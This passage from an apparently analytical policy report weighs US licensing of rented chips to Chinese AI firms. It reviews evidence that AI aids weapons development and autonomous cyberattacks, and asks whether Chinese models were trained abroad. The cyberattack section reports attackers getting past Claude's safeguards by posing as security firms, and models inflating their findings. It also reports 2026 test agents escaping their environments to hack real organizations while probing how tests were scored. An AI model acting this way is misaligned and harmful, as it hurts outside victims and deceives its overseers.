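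5. *A government, criminals or terrorists could use them.* Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which makes this easy to believe for criminals and terrorists, since a published model is available to everyone. But that also makes it harder to blame the rented chips, because the same people can download models from developers who never rented any. The Chinese government could get hold of an unpublished model more easily than a terrorist could. But it already has nuclear weapons and professional hackers, so the model would have to improve on what its own experts can do.

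6. *A license requirement would prevent or delay this.* A large training run needs many chips for months, and the provider can shut off the machines, which gives a license something to act on. A determined developer might still use smaller clusters, smuggled chips or chips at home, and BIS might approve a project whose danger nobody recognized.

The argument fails if any of these six premises is false. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about 26 percent. (The premises are not independent, so this is only an illustration.) A government could reasonably require licenses even if the argument had a one-in-four chance of being right, if the possible harm were a pandemic and the cost were some lost rental income. Requiring them would be less reasonable if licenses did little to reduce the harm or if the actual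 chance were closer to one in a thousand.

The other two aims depend on fewer assumptions. Keeping a general lead requires only that computing power improves AI, that renting chips provides a useful amount of it, and that licensing would reduce the supply. Keeping the technology from China's military also requires that the models or chips would reach the armed forces and be of some use to them, for logistics as much as for weapons. Either aim could therefore justify the rule even if no AI model ever helped anyone build a biological weapon. For the same reason, evidence that Chinese AI companies depend on rented chips supports these two aims much more directly than it supports the fear of mass-casualty misuse.

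### The Chinese government's position

The Chinese government rejects the security justification. After the October 2022 controls, its foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its technological dominance. Chinese officials have since repeated that Washington stretches national security too far and disrupts supply chains that other countries depend on. They see the talk of weapons as a pretext for keeping a general lead. The breadth of the controls gives some support to this objection, but it doesn't show that the other stated aims are insincere, since a government can have several aims at once.

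Beijing acknowledges that people could misuse AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from October 2023, opposes barriers to other countries' AI development but calls for joint efforts to keep AI from terrorists and organized criminals. A nonbinding safety framework, published by China's national cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024, warns that AI could help non-experts design and acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that it could find and exploit software flaws automatically. These dangers are similar to those in the American rule.

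China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with services offered to the public inside China. They prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, among other things, and make providers responsible for what their models produce. They do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so a developer could train a model in Malaysia for internal use without coming under them. China's criminal laws against hacking and illegal weapons would still apply to anyone who misused the model in China.

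## Do AI models make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build?

AI models probably make biological and chemical weapons somewhat easier to build, mainly by supplying knowledge that used to require an expert. They make much less difference to nuclear weapons, because the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. All of the evidence is indirect, because nobody builds a real weapon in a test, and the results are mixed. Beginners do far better on written tests when they have a model, but in the largest laboratory trial they did not clearly do better.

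Many of these studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they already had, usually an internet search. A model's high exam score does not by itself show uplift, because the same facts might be in a textbook, or the hard part might be physical work that a chatbot can't do.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet.

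Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received training only in laboratory safety and how to use LLMs. The people who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The model group did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without models. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance across all participants but met it among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

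Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks and estimated that a person with an LLM was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no benefit, or even with a slightly lower chance of success, but the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

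The trial was too small for tasks this hard, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. Its designers had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the model group would finish the core sequence. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The result is probably due in part to the models' mistakes. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not easily notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

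We can learn less from this trial about the models of late 2026, because participants used mid-2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models, so we don't know whether the trial's figure of 1.4 would now be 1.5 or 5.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or avoid the police, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. A model might help with some of these parts, but an attempt could also fail at any of them.

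### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about problems virologists face in the laboratory. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they identify all the true ones, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists score about 22 percent, even with internet access. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, then its most capable model, scored 56 percent.

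Beginners can get some of this knowledge from models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some with several 2025 models and some with only the internet. On the virology test, novices with only the internet scored 5 percent and those with models scored 28 percent, which was higher than the experts' score.

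Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues found that using models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to a little over 17 percent, so most answers were still wrong. That is about three and a half times the accuracy. They describe it as 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). On most of the tests, the models did better alone than with a novice using them.

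On one long virology task, the novices with models did slightly worse than those without, 53 percent against 58. The researchers suspect that giving everyone the key scientific paper removed most of the models' advantage, which would make sense if the models had mainly been helping people find information. But the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is not very reliable.

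The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading models. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38 percent on its open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored roughly 61 percent. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored almost twice that.

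The institute also found that non-experts who used a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for an experiment with viruses, compared with people who used only the internet. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, because a beginner could easily have a good plan and still fail to keep the cells alive.

The institute says that beginners in its own laboratory studies have succeeded at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link in the one task where they looked for it. The institute gives no numbers for its studies, and people who use a model more may simply be working harder, so its findings are not strong evidence.

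AI models have outscored experts on some tests for a while. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored around 87 percent on a test of theoretical knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, compared with 60 percent for human experts. Outscoring experts on a test of theory does not necessarily mean that a model is close to enabling an attack.

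### The developers' own ratings

In July 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI rated "High" in biology and chemistry, the rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI chose the rating as a precaution and did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could provide this help, although Fortune (2025) wrote that the rating means it can. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it rated GPT-5's reasoning model "High".

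The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, praised this approach in *Risky Business*. The approach is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, because proof might not come until an attack. But a precautionary rating shows only that OpenAI could not rule out the danger.

Anthropic uses two thresholds, one for known weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second if it can replace the world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

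Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the first threshold, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. It concluded that the model falls short of the second, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic made the same two judgments about Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and about Mythos 5.1 in September. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the second threshold.

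The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be near the second threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

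With three teams on each side, this result could easily be luck, and the time saved is only an estimate. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers said the model sometimes carried out a flawed request after identifying the flaw, and that its output was too optimistic and rarely contained new ideas.

Anthropic and OpenAI have an interest in the outcome of these evaluations. A finding of serious danger can delay a product or limit who may buy it. But it also advertises the model's power, and may encourage rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. It isn't obvious which incentive is stronger.

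The companies also write the thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to be whether a model could assist expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In 2026 the company changed it to whether a model could replace world-leading specialists, and called the change a clarification. The new threshold seems harder to meet. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can "likely accelerate" well-resourced expert teams at developing novel biological weapons, so the model might have crossed the old threshold.

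Outside testing is limited. Anthropic had the consulting firm Deloitte test Mythos 5 for dangerous biological abilities, and used tests that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped develop. Anthropic chose these partners and reported the results itself. The UK institute is more independent, although it works with the companies to improve their safeguards. Hong and colleagues took some funding from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They say the forum advised on their study's design but had no authority over it.

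Unlike most outsiders, the developers can test versions of a model without its safeguards. The public versions often refuse dangerous requests, and companies run separate programs that block some of what gets through. The UK institute has still found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. This took experts 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

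### Biological design models

The main risk of models trained on DNA or protein sequences, such as Evo 2, is that someone who already has a laboratory could use them to design something new. These models do not explain laboratory work to beginners.

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. So a model can design a working virus, at least when it has a known virus as a template and experts build and test the results. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data, so the experiment didn't test whether a model could design a dangerous human virus.

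General-purpose models are getting better at the same kind of work. For Anthropic, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics compared Mythos 5 with 57 skilled people at predicting how well RNA sequences would work and designing better ones. On average, the model's designs were better than those of at least three-quarters of the participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. In another test, it was better than a standard application of a specialized protein model at predicting which variants of a harmless virus would assemble correctly.

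Anthropic calls these tests necessary but insufficient evidence that a model could design novel biological sequences. Designing one short sequence is much easier than designing a virus that survives, spreads and causes disease. But a general-purpose model can use design software and explain the results, so beginners may eventually get some of the benefit of tools that now require an expert.

### Chemical weapons

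There is less evidence on chemical weapons, but it is similar. The UK institute found that models have also scored above its expert baseline in chemistry, though by less than in biology. Experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic rated its help with chemical weapons at or near the level of a specialist in a few areas, which was higher than the typical rating for biology.

Anthropic also compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet, and reported significant uplift. With only three people in one group, the comparison can't be very precise. The model made arithmetic errors, gave invented quantities in the same confident tone as real ones, and wrote instructions for larger-scale production that only trained chemists could carry out.

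That last limitation may matter most, because a chemical weapon, unlike a contagious disease, does not multiply after release. To kill many people, an attacker has to make a large amount and spread it effectively. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, plenty of money and its own production facility, but its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen people. A chatbot might have helped the cult avoid some mistakes, but it could not have produced the nerve gas.

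A small group could therefore more plausibly acquire chemical weapons than a nuclear bomb, but chemical weapons are less likely than an engineered pandemic to kill millions. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a single rating for "chemical and biological" risk, which can hide this difference between chemical and biological weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial facilities, years of work and a lot of money, and foreign governments and international inspectors watch for signs of it. Well over three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's budget went on producing these materials, far more than on designing the bombs.

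Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb even in the 1960s. In a secret American experiment, a few young physicists with no weapons experience used public information to produce a bomb design that the government judged credible. They could not have built the bomb because they had no nuclear material. A terrorist group with a very good AI model would have the same problem. A government trying to build its first weapon might use a model to run its facilities or organize its purchases more efficiently, but this would help only modestly.

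Public evidence on nuclear risks from AI models is also limited because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested some of Anthropic's models, but a detailed public account of the tests would reveal what the agency considers dangerous.

The chips themselves might also help with nuclear weapons, because scientists use supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions. These simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, since small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps, but AI chips are designed mainly for less precise numbers. According to NVIDIA's data sheet, an H100 can do at most 67 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit speed. The newer B300 can do only a little over 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second.

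TPP, the measure BIS uses for licensing, is therefore a poor guide to a chip's value for weapons simulation. At the November 2026 rule's threshold, 758 H100s have a combined 64-bit peak of about 51,000 trillion operations per second. A cluster of B300s with the same aggregate TPP would have less than 1 percent of that. (Software can use several low-precision operations to imitate a high-precision one, which makes up some of the difference for certain calculations.)

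Even so, the H100 cluster would be fast by historical standards. ASC Purple, a supercomputer that the United States installed in 2005 to simulate its nuclear weapons, had a peak of about 100 trillion operations per second. The H100 cluster's peak would be roughly 500 times as high, though real simulations would run well below peak speed on either machine. AI chips like the H100 can run such simulations but are not the best tool for the job, and NVIDIA's newest chips are becoming less suited to it.

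China seems to have little reason to rent chips abroad for nuclear weapons work. It has its own supercomputers and data from decades of nuclear tests, and renting would mean putting some of its most secret software on machines that a foreign company controls. A country without nuclear weapons would still need to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium before it could build one.

### What a novice gains and what a state gains

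A novice lacks knowledge, practical skill, equipment and materials, and a model supplies mostly knowledge. The laboratory trial suggests that in 2025 this was not enough for most people to finish even a simplified sequence of tasks in a laboratory already equipped for them. But there are many novices, so a small increase in each one's chance of success could still matter if more of them tried.

A government with a weapons program already has experts, equipment and money. An AI model would speed up its work, help in fields where it has few specialists, and perhaps give it more ideas to test. Anthropic's results suggest that these gains could be substantial, because testers who already knew more got more out of Mythos 5. An expert can also catch the mistakes that misled beginners in the laboratory trial.

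The BIS rule seems to be mainly about this second kind of uplift, but researchers have studied it much less. The laboratory trial included no experts. The closest evidence is Anthropic's work on novel weapons, which depends on small exercises and expert opinion. Nobody made or tested the resulting biological designs, so it is unclear whether any would have worked.

Anthropic's safeguards would also do less to stop a state. The company thinks a sophisticated, well-funded state that tried hard could have a "significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It doesn't believe such states are currently prioritizing this. A state could also train its own model without safeguards, or remove them from an open-weight model, so the abilities of Chinese models matter separately from those of American ones.

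A group with a few trained scientists, such as Aum Shinrikyo, is somewhere between a novice and a state. Such a group would know enough to notice many of a model's errors, but a model might help it most in the fields where it lacked specialists. It might also be more willing than a government to release a disease it could not control, since a government would have to worry about its own population and about retaliation.

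## Can AI models carry out cyberattacks on their own?

AI models can do most of the work of a cyberattack on their own, at least against weakly defended targets. In the best-known real attacks, people chose the victims or set up the system, but a model did much of the rest. In tests, the best models of 2026 have taken over entire simulated company networks. Several developers also reported that year that their models had broken into real organizations during tests meant to stay in a closed environment.

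### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company named GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

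Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A person entered a target, and the group's software divided the attack into small jobs for many copies of Claude. These copies mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved certain steps, such as the move from examining a system to breaking into it, and the choice of which data to take.

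The company doesn't explain how it calculated this percentage, and the result depends on what is counted. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. Measured by time, the human did between 1 and 14 percent of the work. But the operator made the most important decision, and someone had already chosen the victim.

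The model also frequently overstated what it had found, claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some outside security researchers doubted the account when it came out. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could have looked for in their own networks. It also didn't publish its evidence that the Chinese state was behind the group. Skeptics also pointed out that hackers have automated parts of their work for years, and that the group relied mostly on standard open-source tools.

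These are good reasons to treat the percentage and the attribution as the claims of one company, which also sells AI for cyber defense. There is less reason to doubt that the attack happened, because Anthropic could see what the accounts were asking Claude to do.

The attackers used Claude, an American model, through its ordinary service. They did not train a model, and Claude ran on computing power that Anthropic provided, so a limit on renting chips to Chinese companies would not have stopped them. They got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

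The group relied on Anthropic, which noticed the activity and banned the accounts over the following ten days. If hackers run their own copy of a model, no developer can watch them or shut them off. Chips therefore matter to attackers partly because they allow this privacy, although a campaign against 30 targets would need only a small number.

### Google's claim of a fully automated attack

On 16 November 2026, Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that its analysts had found a system called exploit_agent on a server that hackers had left exposed to the internet. The system monitored popular web software for security updates, worked out which flaw each update fixed, wrote code to exploit that flaw and launched it without human approval. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), it used several language models, including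 leading commercial models and others running on local machines.

The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a group or government. The evidence that the hackers spoke Russian is a set of Russian comments in the code (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). This is suggestive, but hackers can easily add comments in another language.

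The headlines overstated the evidence. Otto writes that no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting the flaws. A person must have set up the server and connected it to the models. It is unclear whether a model or a person ran the scripts for the later stages.

It is also unclear how well the system worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organizations the hackers had broken into, or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent had produced the stolen data. The data could have come from a more conventional attack by the same people. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* quotes Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, who described the automated process as one used "to gain unauthorised access to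 organisations", which implies that it succeeded at least once. The article also quotes Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, who spoke more cautiously of an "attempted break-in".

The word "first" is also open to dispute. Vanderlee called it the first example "that we identified", and in September Google had still not observed an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two other companies had already made similar claims. Anthropic believed that GTG-1002 was the first documented large-scale attack to run largely without human intervention. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig announced the first ransomware attack by an AI agent, in which the attacker makes a victim's data unreadable and demands payment to restore it.

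In that case, which Sysdig called JadePuffer, the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items and took 31 seconds to diagnose a failed login. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent never saved the decryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data. Sysdig later clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied stolen credentials, according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*.

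| Case | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Most steps of the intrusions, including sorting stolen data | Chose targets, approved break-ins and data theft |
| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | The technical work of one intrusion and the encryption of data | Chose the victim, set up servers, supplied credentials |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Found flaws, wrote exploits and launched them | Set up the system; role after a break-in unknown |

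Google's case probably involved the most automation in turning a new flaw into an attack. In the other two cases, the intrusion went deeper into the victims' networks, or at least there is better evidence that it did.

### Partly automated attacks and stolen AI access

An attack can do a lot of damage without being fully automated. In August 2026, attackers used two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing office printers, against hundreds of organizations. The attacks began four days after the flaws became public. The attackers probably used AI to build and test the exploits and to compile a list of targets, and they went from initial access to control of a network within minutes, according to TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. People may well have directed the campaign throughout, but it had far more confirmed victims than exploit_agent.

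Hackers can also download much of the software they need. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing network security, since at least August. Their targets included banks, hospitals, energy companies and government bodies. Google found similar tools used against an American aerospace organization and organizations across Asia. It also found evidence that a group linked to China was building its own, likely for espionage. Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity", meaning they work faster but leave traces that make them easier to catch.

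Criminals have also found ways to get the computing power. Some break into companies' cloud accounts and use the AI models there, at times costing the victim more than $100,000 in a day. Others resell this access for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, Help Net Security reports. Criminals who buy it don't need to train their own model or rent a cluster, and may be using the best American models.

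### The UK's simulated attacks

Controlled tests are better for measuring what a model can do without help. The UK government's AI Security Institute builds practice networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step takeover of a company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The model also solved 73 percent of the institute's expert-level "capture the flag" problems, which require getting past a system's security to find a hidden piece of text.

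A newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts in May. It was also the first model to finish the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (both results quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control equipment, so it is more relevant to the danger of physical disruption than a test on office computers.

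With only ten attempts at The Last Ones, chance alone would quite often give one of two equally good versions three more successes than the other. The success on Cooling Tower is therefore a useful second sign that the newer version had improved.

In a long attack, a small improvement in reliability at each step can also double a model's chance of finishing. If all 32 steps are equally hard and independent, and a single failure ends the attempt, a model that finishes 30 percent of the time must succeed at each step about 96.3 percent of the time (0.963^32 ≈ 0.3). To finish 60 percent of the time, it needs about 98.4 percent. Real attacks are less strict, because a model can retry a failed step.

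The ranges had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a model did not have to avoid detection. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as stressing that Mythos Preview "was explicitly directed and given network access". A real attacker has to get into the network first, which can be the hard part, although many start with a stolen password.

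The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The institute tracks this improvement by how long the cyber tasks that models can complete would take a person. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8-fold per year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth per year.

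Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In May, it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A doubling time describes the best models available, so we can't use it to predict when a particular Chinese or open-weight model will reach the same level.

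### OpenAI's Critical rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level, the highest in its ratings of its own models' cyber risk. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

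This is a much stronger claim than the UK institute's results for Mythos Preview support, because the institute's practice networks were weakly defended. As with the ratings for biological weapons, OpenAI wrote the threshold itself and may have been cautious. But OpenAI responded to the rating by limiting the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, which suggests the rating was more than advertising.

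### The agent incidents of 2026

The developers got some evidence about real systems by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skill. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have mainly been trying to learn how the test would be scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during misconfigured tests.

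Google's Gemini models also hacked three companies. Geller attributes this to the same defects in the testing environment that had caused trouble at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (*Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, 2026).

These incidents partly address the objection to simulated networks, because the organizations were real and had not prepared their systems for a test. The developers also had little reason to exaggerate such embarrassing mistakes. But we don't know how many real systems the models tried and failed to enter, and those they did enter may have had unusually weak security. The developers had far more computing power than most criminals, so a criminal with the same model might not have got as far.

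No one at these companies had decided to attack the organizations. GTG-1002 raised the question of how much work people could hand over to a model. The incidents at these companies suggest that a badly designed test can also lead a model to attack outsiders. This is a problem of controlling one's own AI, and it would exist even if nobody wanted to misuse it.

### Stronger evidence than for weapons

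The evidence for automated cyberattacks is much stronger than the evidence that AI helps people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Automated cyberattacks have already had real victims, whereas the research on weapons relies on written tests, harmless laboratory work and expert opinion. Tests of cyberattacks are also more realistic, because a model that breaks into a practice network takes the same kinds of steps it would take in a real one. In biology, by contrast, a good plan can still fail in the laboratory.

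This evidence shows what models can do more clearly than it shows how much they add to an attacker's abilities. A state-sponsored group probably had skilled hackers before it used Claude. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organizations it could have attacked without the model, or how long that would have taken. Anthropic argues that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks of this size, but it describes GTG-1002 as well-resourced and professional.

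The harm in these cases was also limited. They involved espionage, stolen data and attempted extortion, and the public accounts include no deaths or long outages of essential services. An automated attack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill people, and the result on Cooling Tower makes such an attack somewhat easier to imagine. There is good evidence that models can break into systems, but much less that they can cause a catastrophe.

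### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software, and they have some advantages over attackers. A software company has its own source code, which an attacker often lacks, and can search it before releasing the product. It can also get authorized access to models that are closed to the public. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too powerful for general release and first made it available to selected organizations for defensive work, under Project Glasswing.

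There are signs that defenders can counter AI-assisted attacks. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes an attacker who planned to use a previously unknown flaw on a large scale, with an exploit that Google believes AI helped develop. Google found the exploit first and says this may have prevented the attack. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyze the large amount of data from the GTG-1002 campaign.

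But fixing a flaw doesn't help until people install the update, and publishing the update can show attackers where to look. The faster attackers write an exploit, the more organizations are still vulnerable when the attack begins, even if defenders install updates as quickly as before. Suppose the share of organizations without an update halves every ten days. If attackers need 20 days to write an exploit, 25 percent of the organizations are still vulnerable. If they need four days, as in the PaperCut campaign, the share is about 76 percent, and if they need one day, it is 93 percent.

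This seems to be the main danger for now. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. He concludes in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that defenders will have to use AI agents too. Google has an interest in this conclusion because it sells such a defense, which it promotes in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). But the arithmetic above also supports using AI agents, at least for installing updates quickly.

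Attackers are also exploiting previously unknown flaws more often. Google counted 22 such flaws in use in August 2026, compared with an average of eight per month in 2025. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws. However, one month is weak evidence of a trend, and the count could also have risen because defenders have become better at noticing attacks.

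AI creates extra work for defenders as well. After the developers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. Most didn't work and were probably AI-generated, but security teams still had to check them. Attackers can also break in through defenders' own AI tools. Google found that hackers it suspects of working for North Korea had tampered with a coding assistant inside cryptocurrency companies so that it installed malware when started.

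Organizations that can act on what a model finds will probably get most of the gains. A large cloud company can repair its own software and update thousands of servers within hours. A small hospital may depend on a supplier for updates and have equipment it can't easily turn off to install them. Costello thinks government hackers still have an edge in long, carefully targeted operations, while AI makes it easier for ordinary criminals to start hacking. If so, the organizations most at risk are those that were too small to interest a skilled hacker but that a criminal would attack if a model needed only a few minutes to do it.

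## Has any Chinese company trained a dangerous model on rented chips?

A Chinese company has quite possibly trained a dangerous model on rented chips, but nobody has shown it publicly. The best candidate is Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. K3 took over a simulated company network once in ten attempts, and a White House official says Moonshot used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. But no public evidence connects K3, or any other model trained on rented chips, to a weapon of mass destruction or an automated attack on a real victim.

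### The chips behind the best-known models

AI companies seldom disclose where they train their models. When Moonshot introduced K3, it said only that it had optimized and tested the model on Nvidia's H200 and on an unnamed chip from another company, according to Thanh Niên's *Moonshot AI bị nghi huấn luyện Kimi K3 bằng GPU Blackwell*. Its technical documents do not mention Blackwell chips, but Moonshot could still have trained K3 on them, because a company can train a model on one kind of chip and test it on another.

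Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. This supports part of what White House official Michael Kratsios claimed in July. No single supplier had enough Blackwells, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers and improved the connections between data centers, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*.

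The location of those data centers matters, and Chinese cloud providers operate both in China and abroad. If the chips were in Thailand, Moonshot's use of them was probably legal at the time. If they were in China, someone had probably smuggled them in. Moonshot would still have been renting them, but K3 would be an example of diversion rather than the remote access that the November 2026 rule addresses.

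Other reports of Moonshot renting chips don't settle this. The contracts for 32 servers that Bloomberg found date from August, after K3's release, and the talks in Europe led to no known deal. In July, a spokesperson told Schwartz, a reporter at The Information, that BIS was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot were using advanced US chips, but the existence of an investigation doesn't show that they were.

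The Financial Times's report on Alibaba and ByteDance is more direct about training abroad, but its sources did not say which model was trained in which data center. Alibaba's 2026 model Qwen 3.8 Max may have been trained on the same Southeast Asian clusters.

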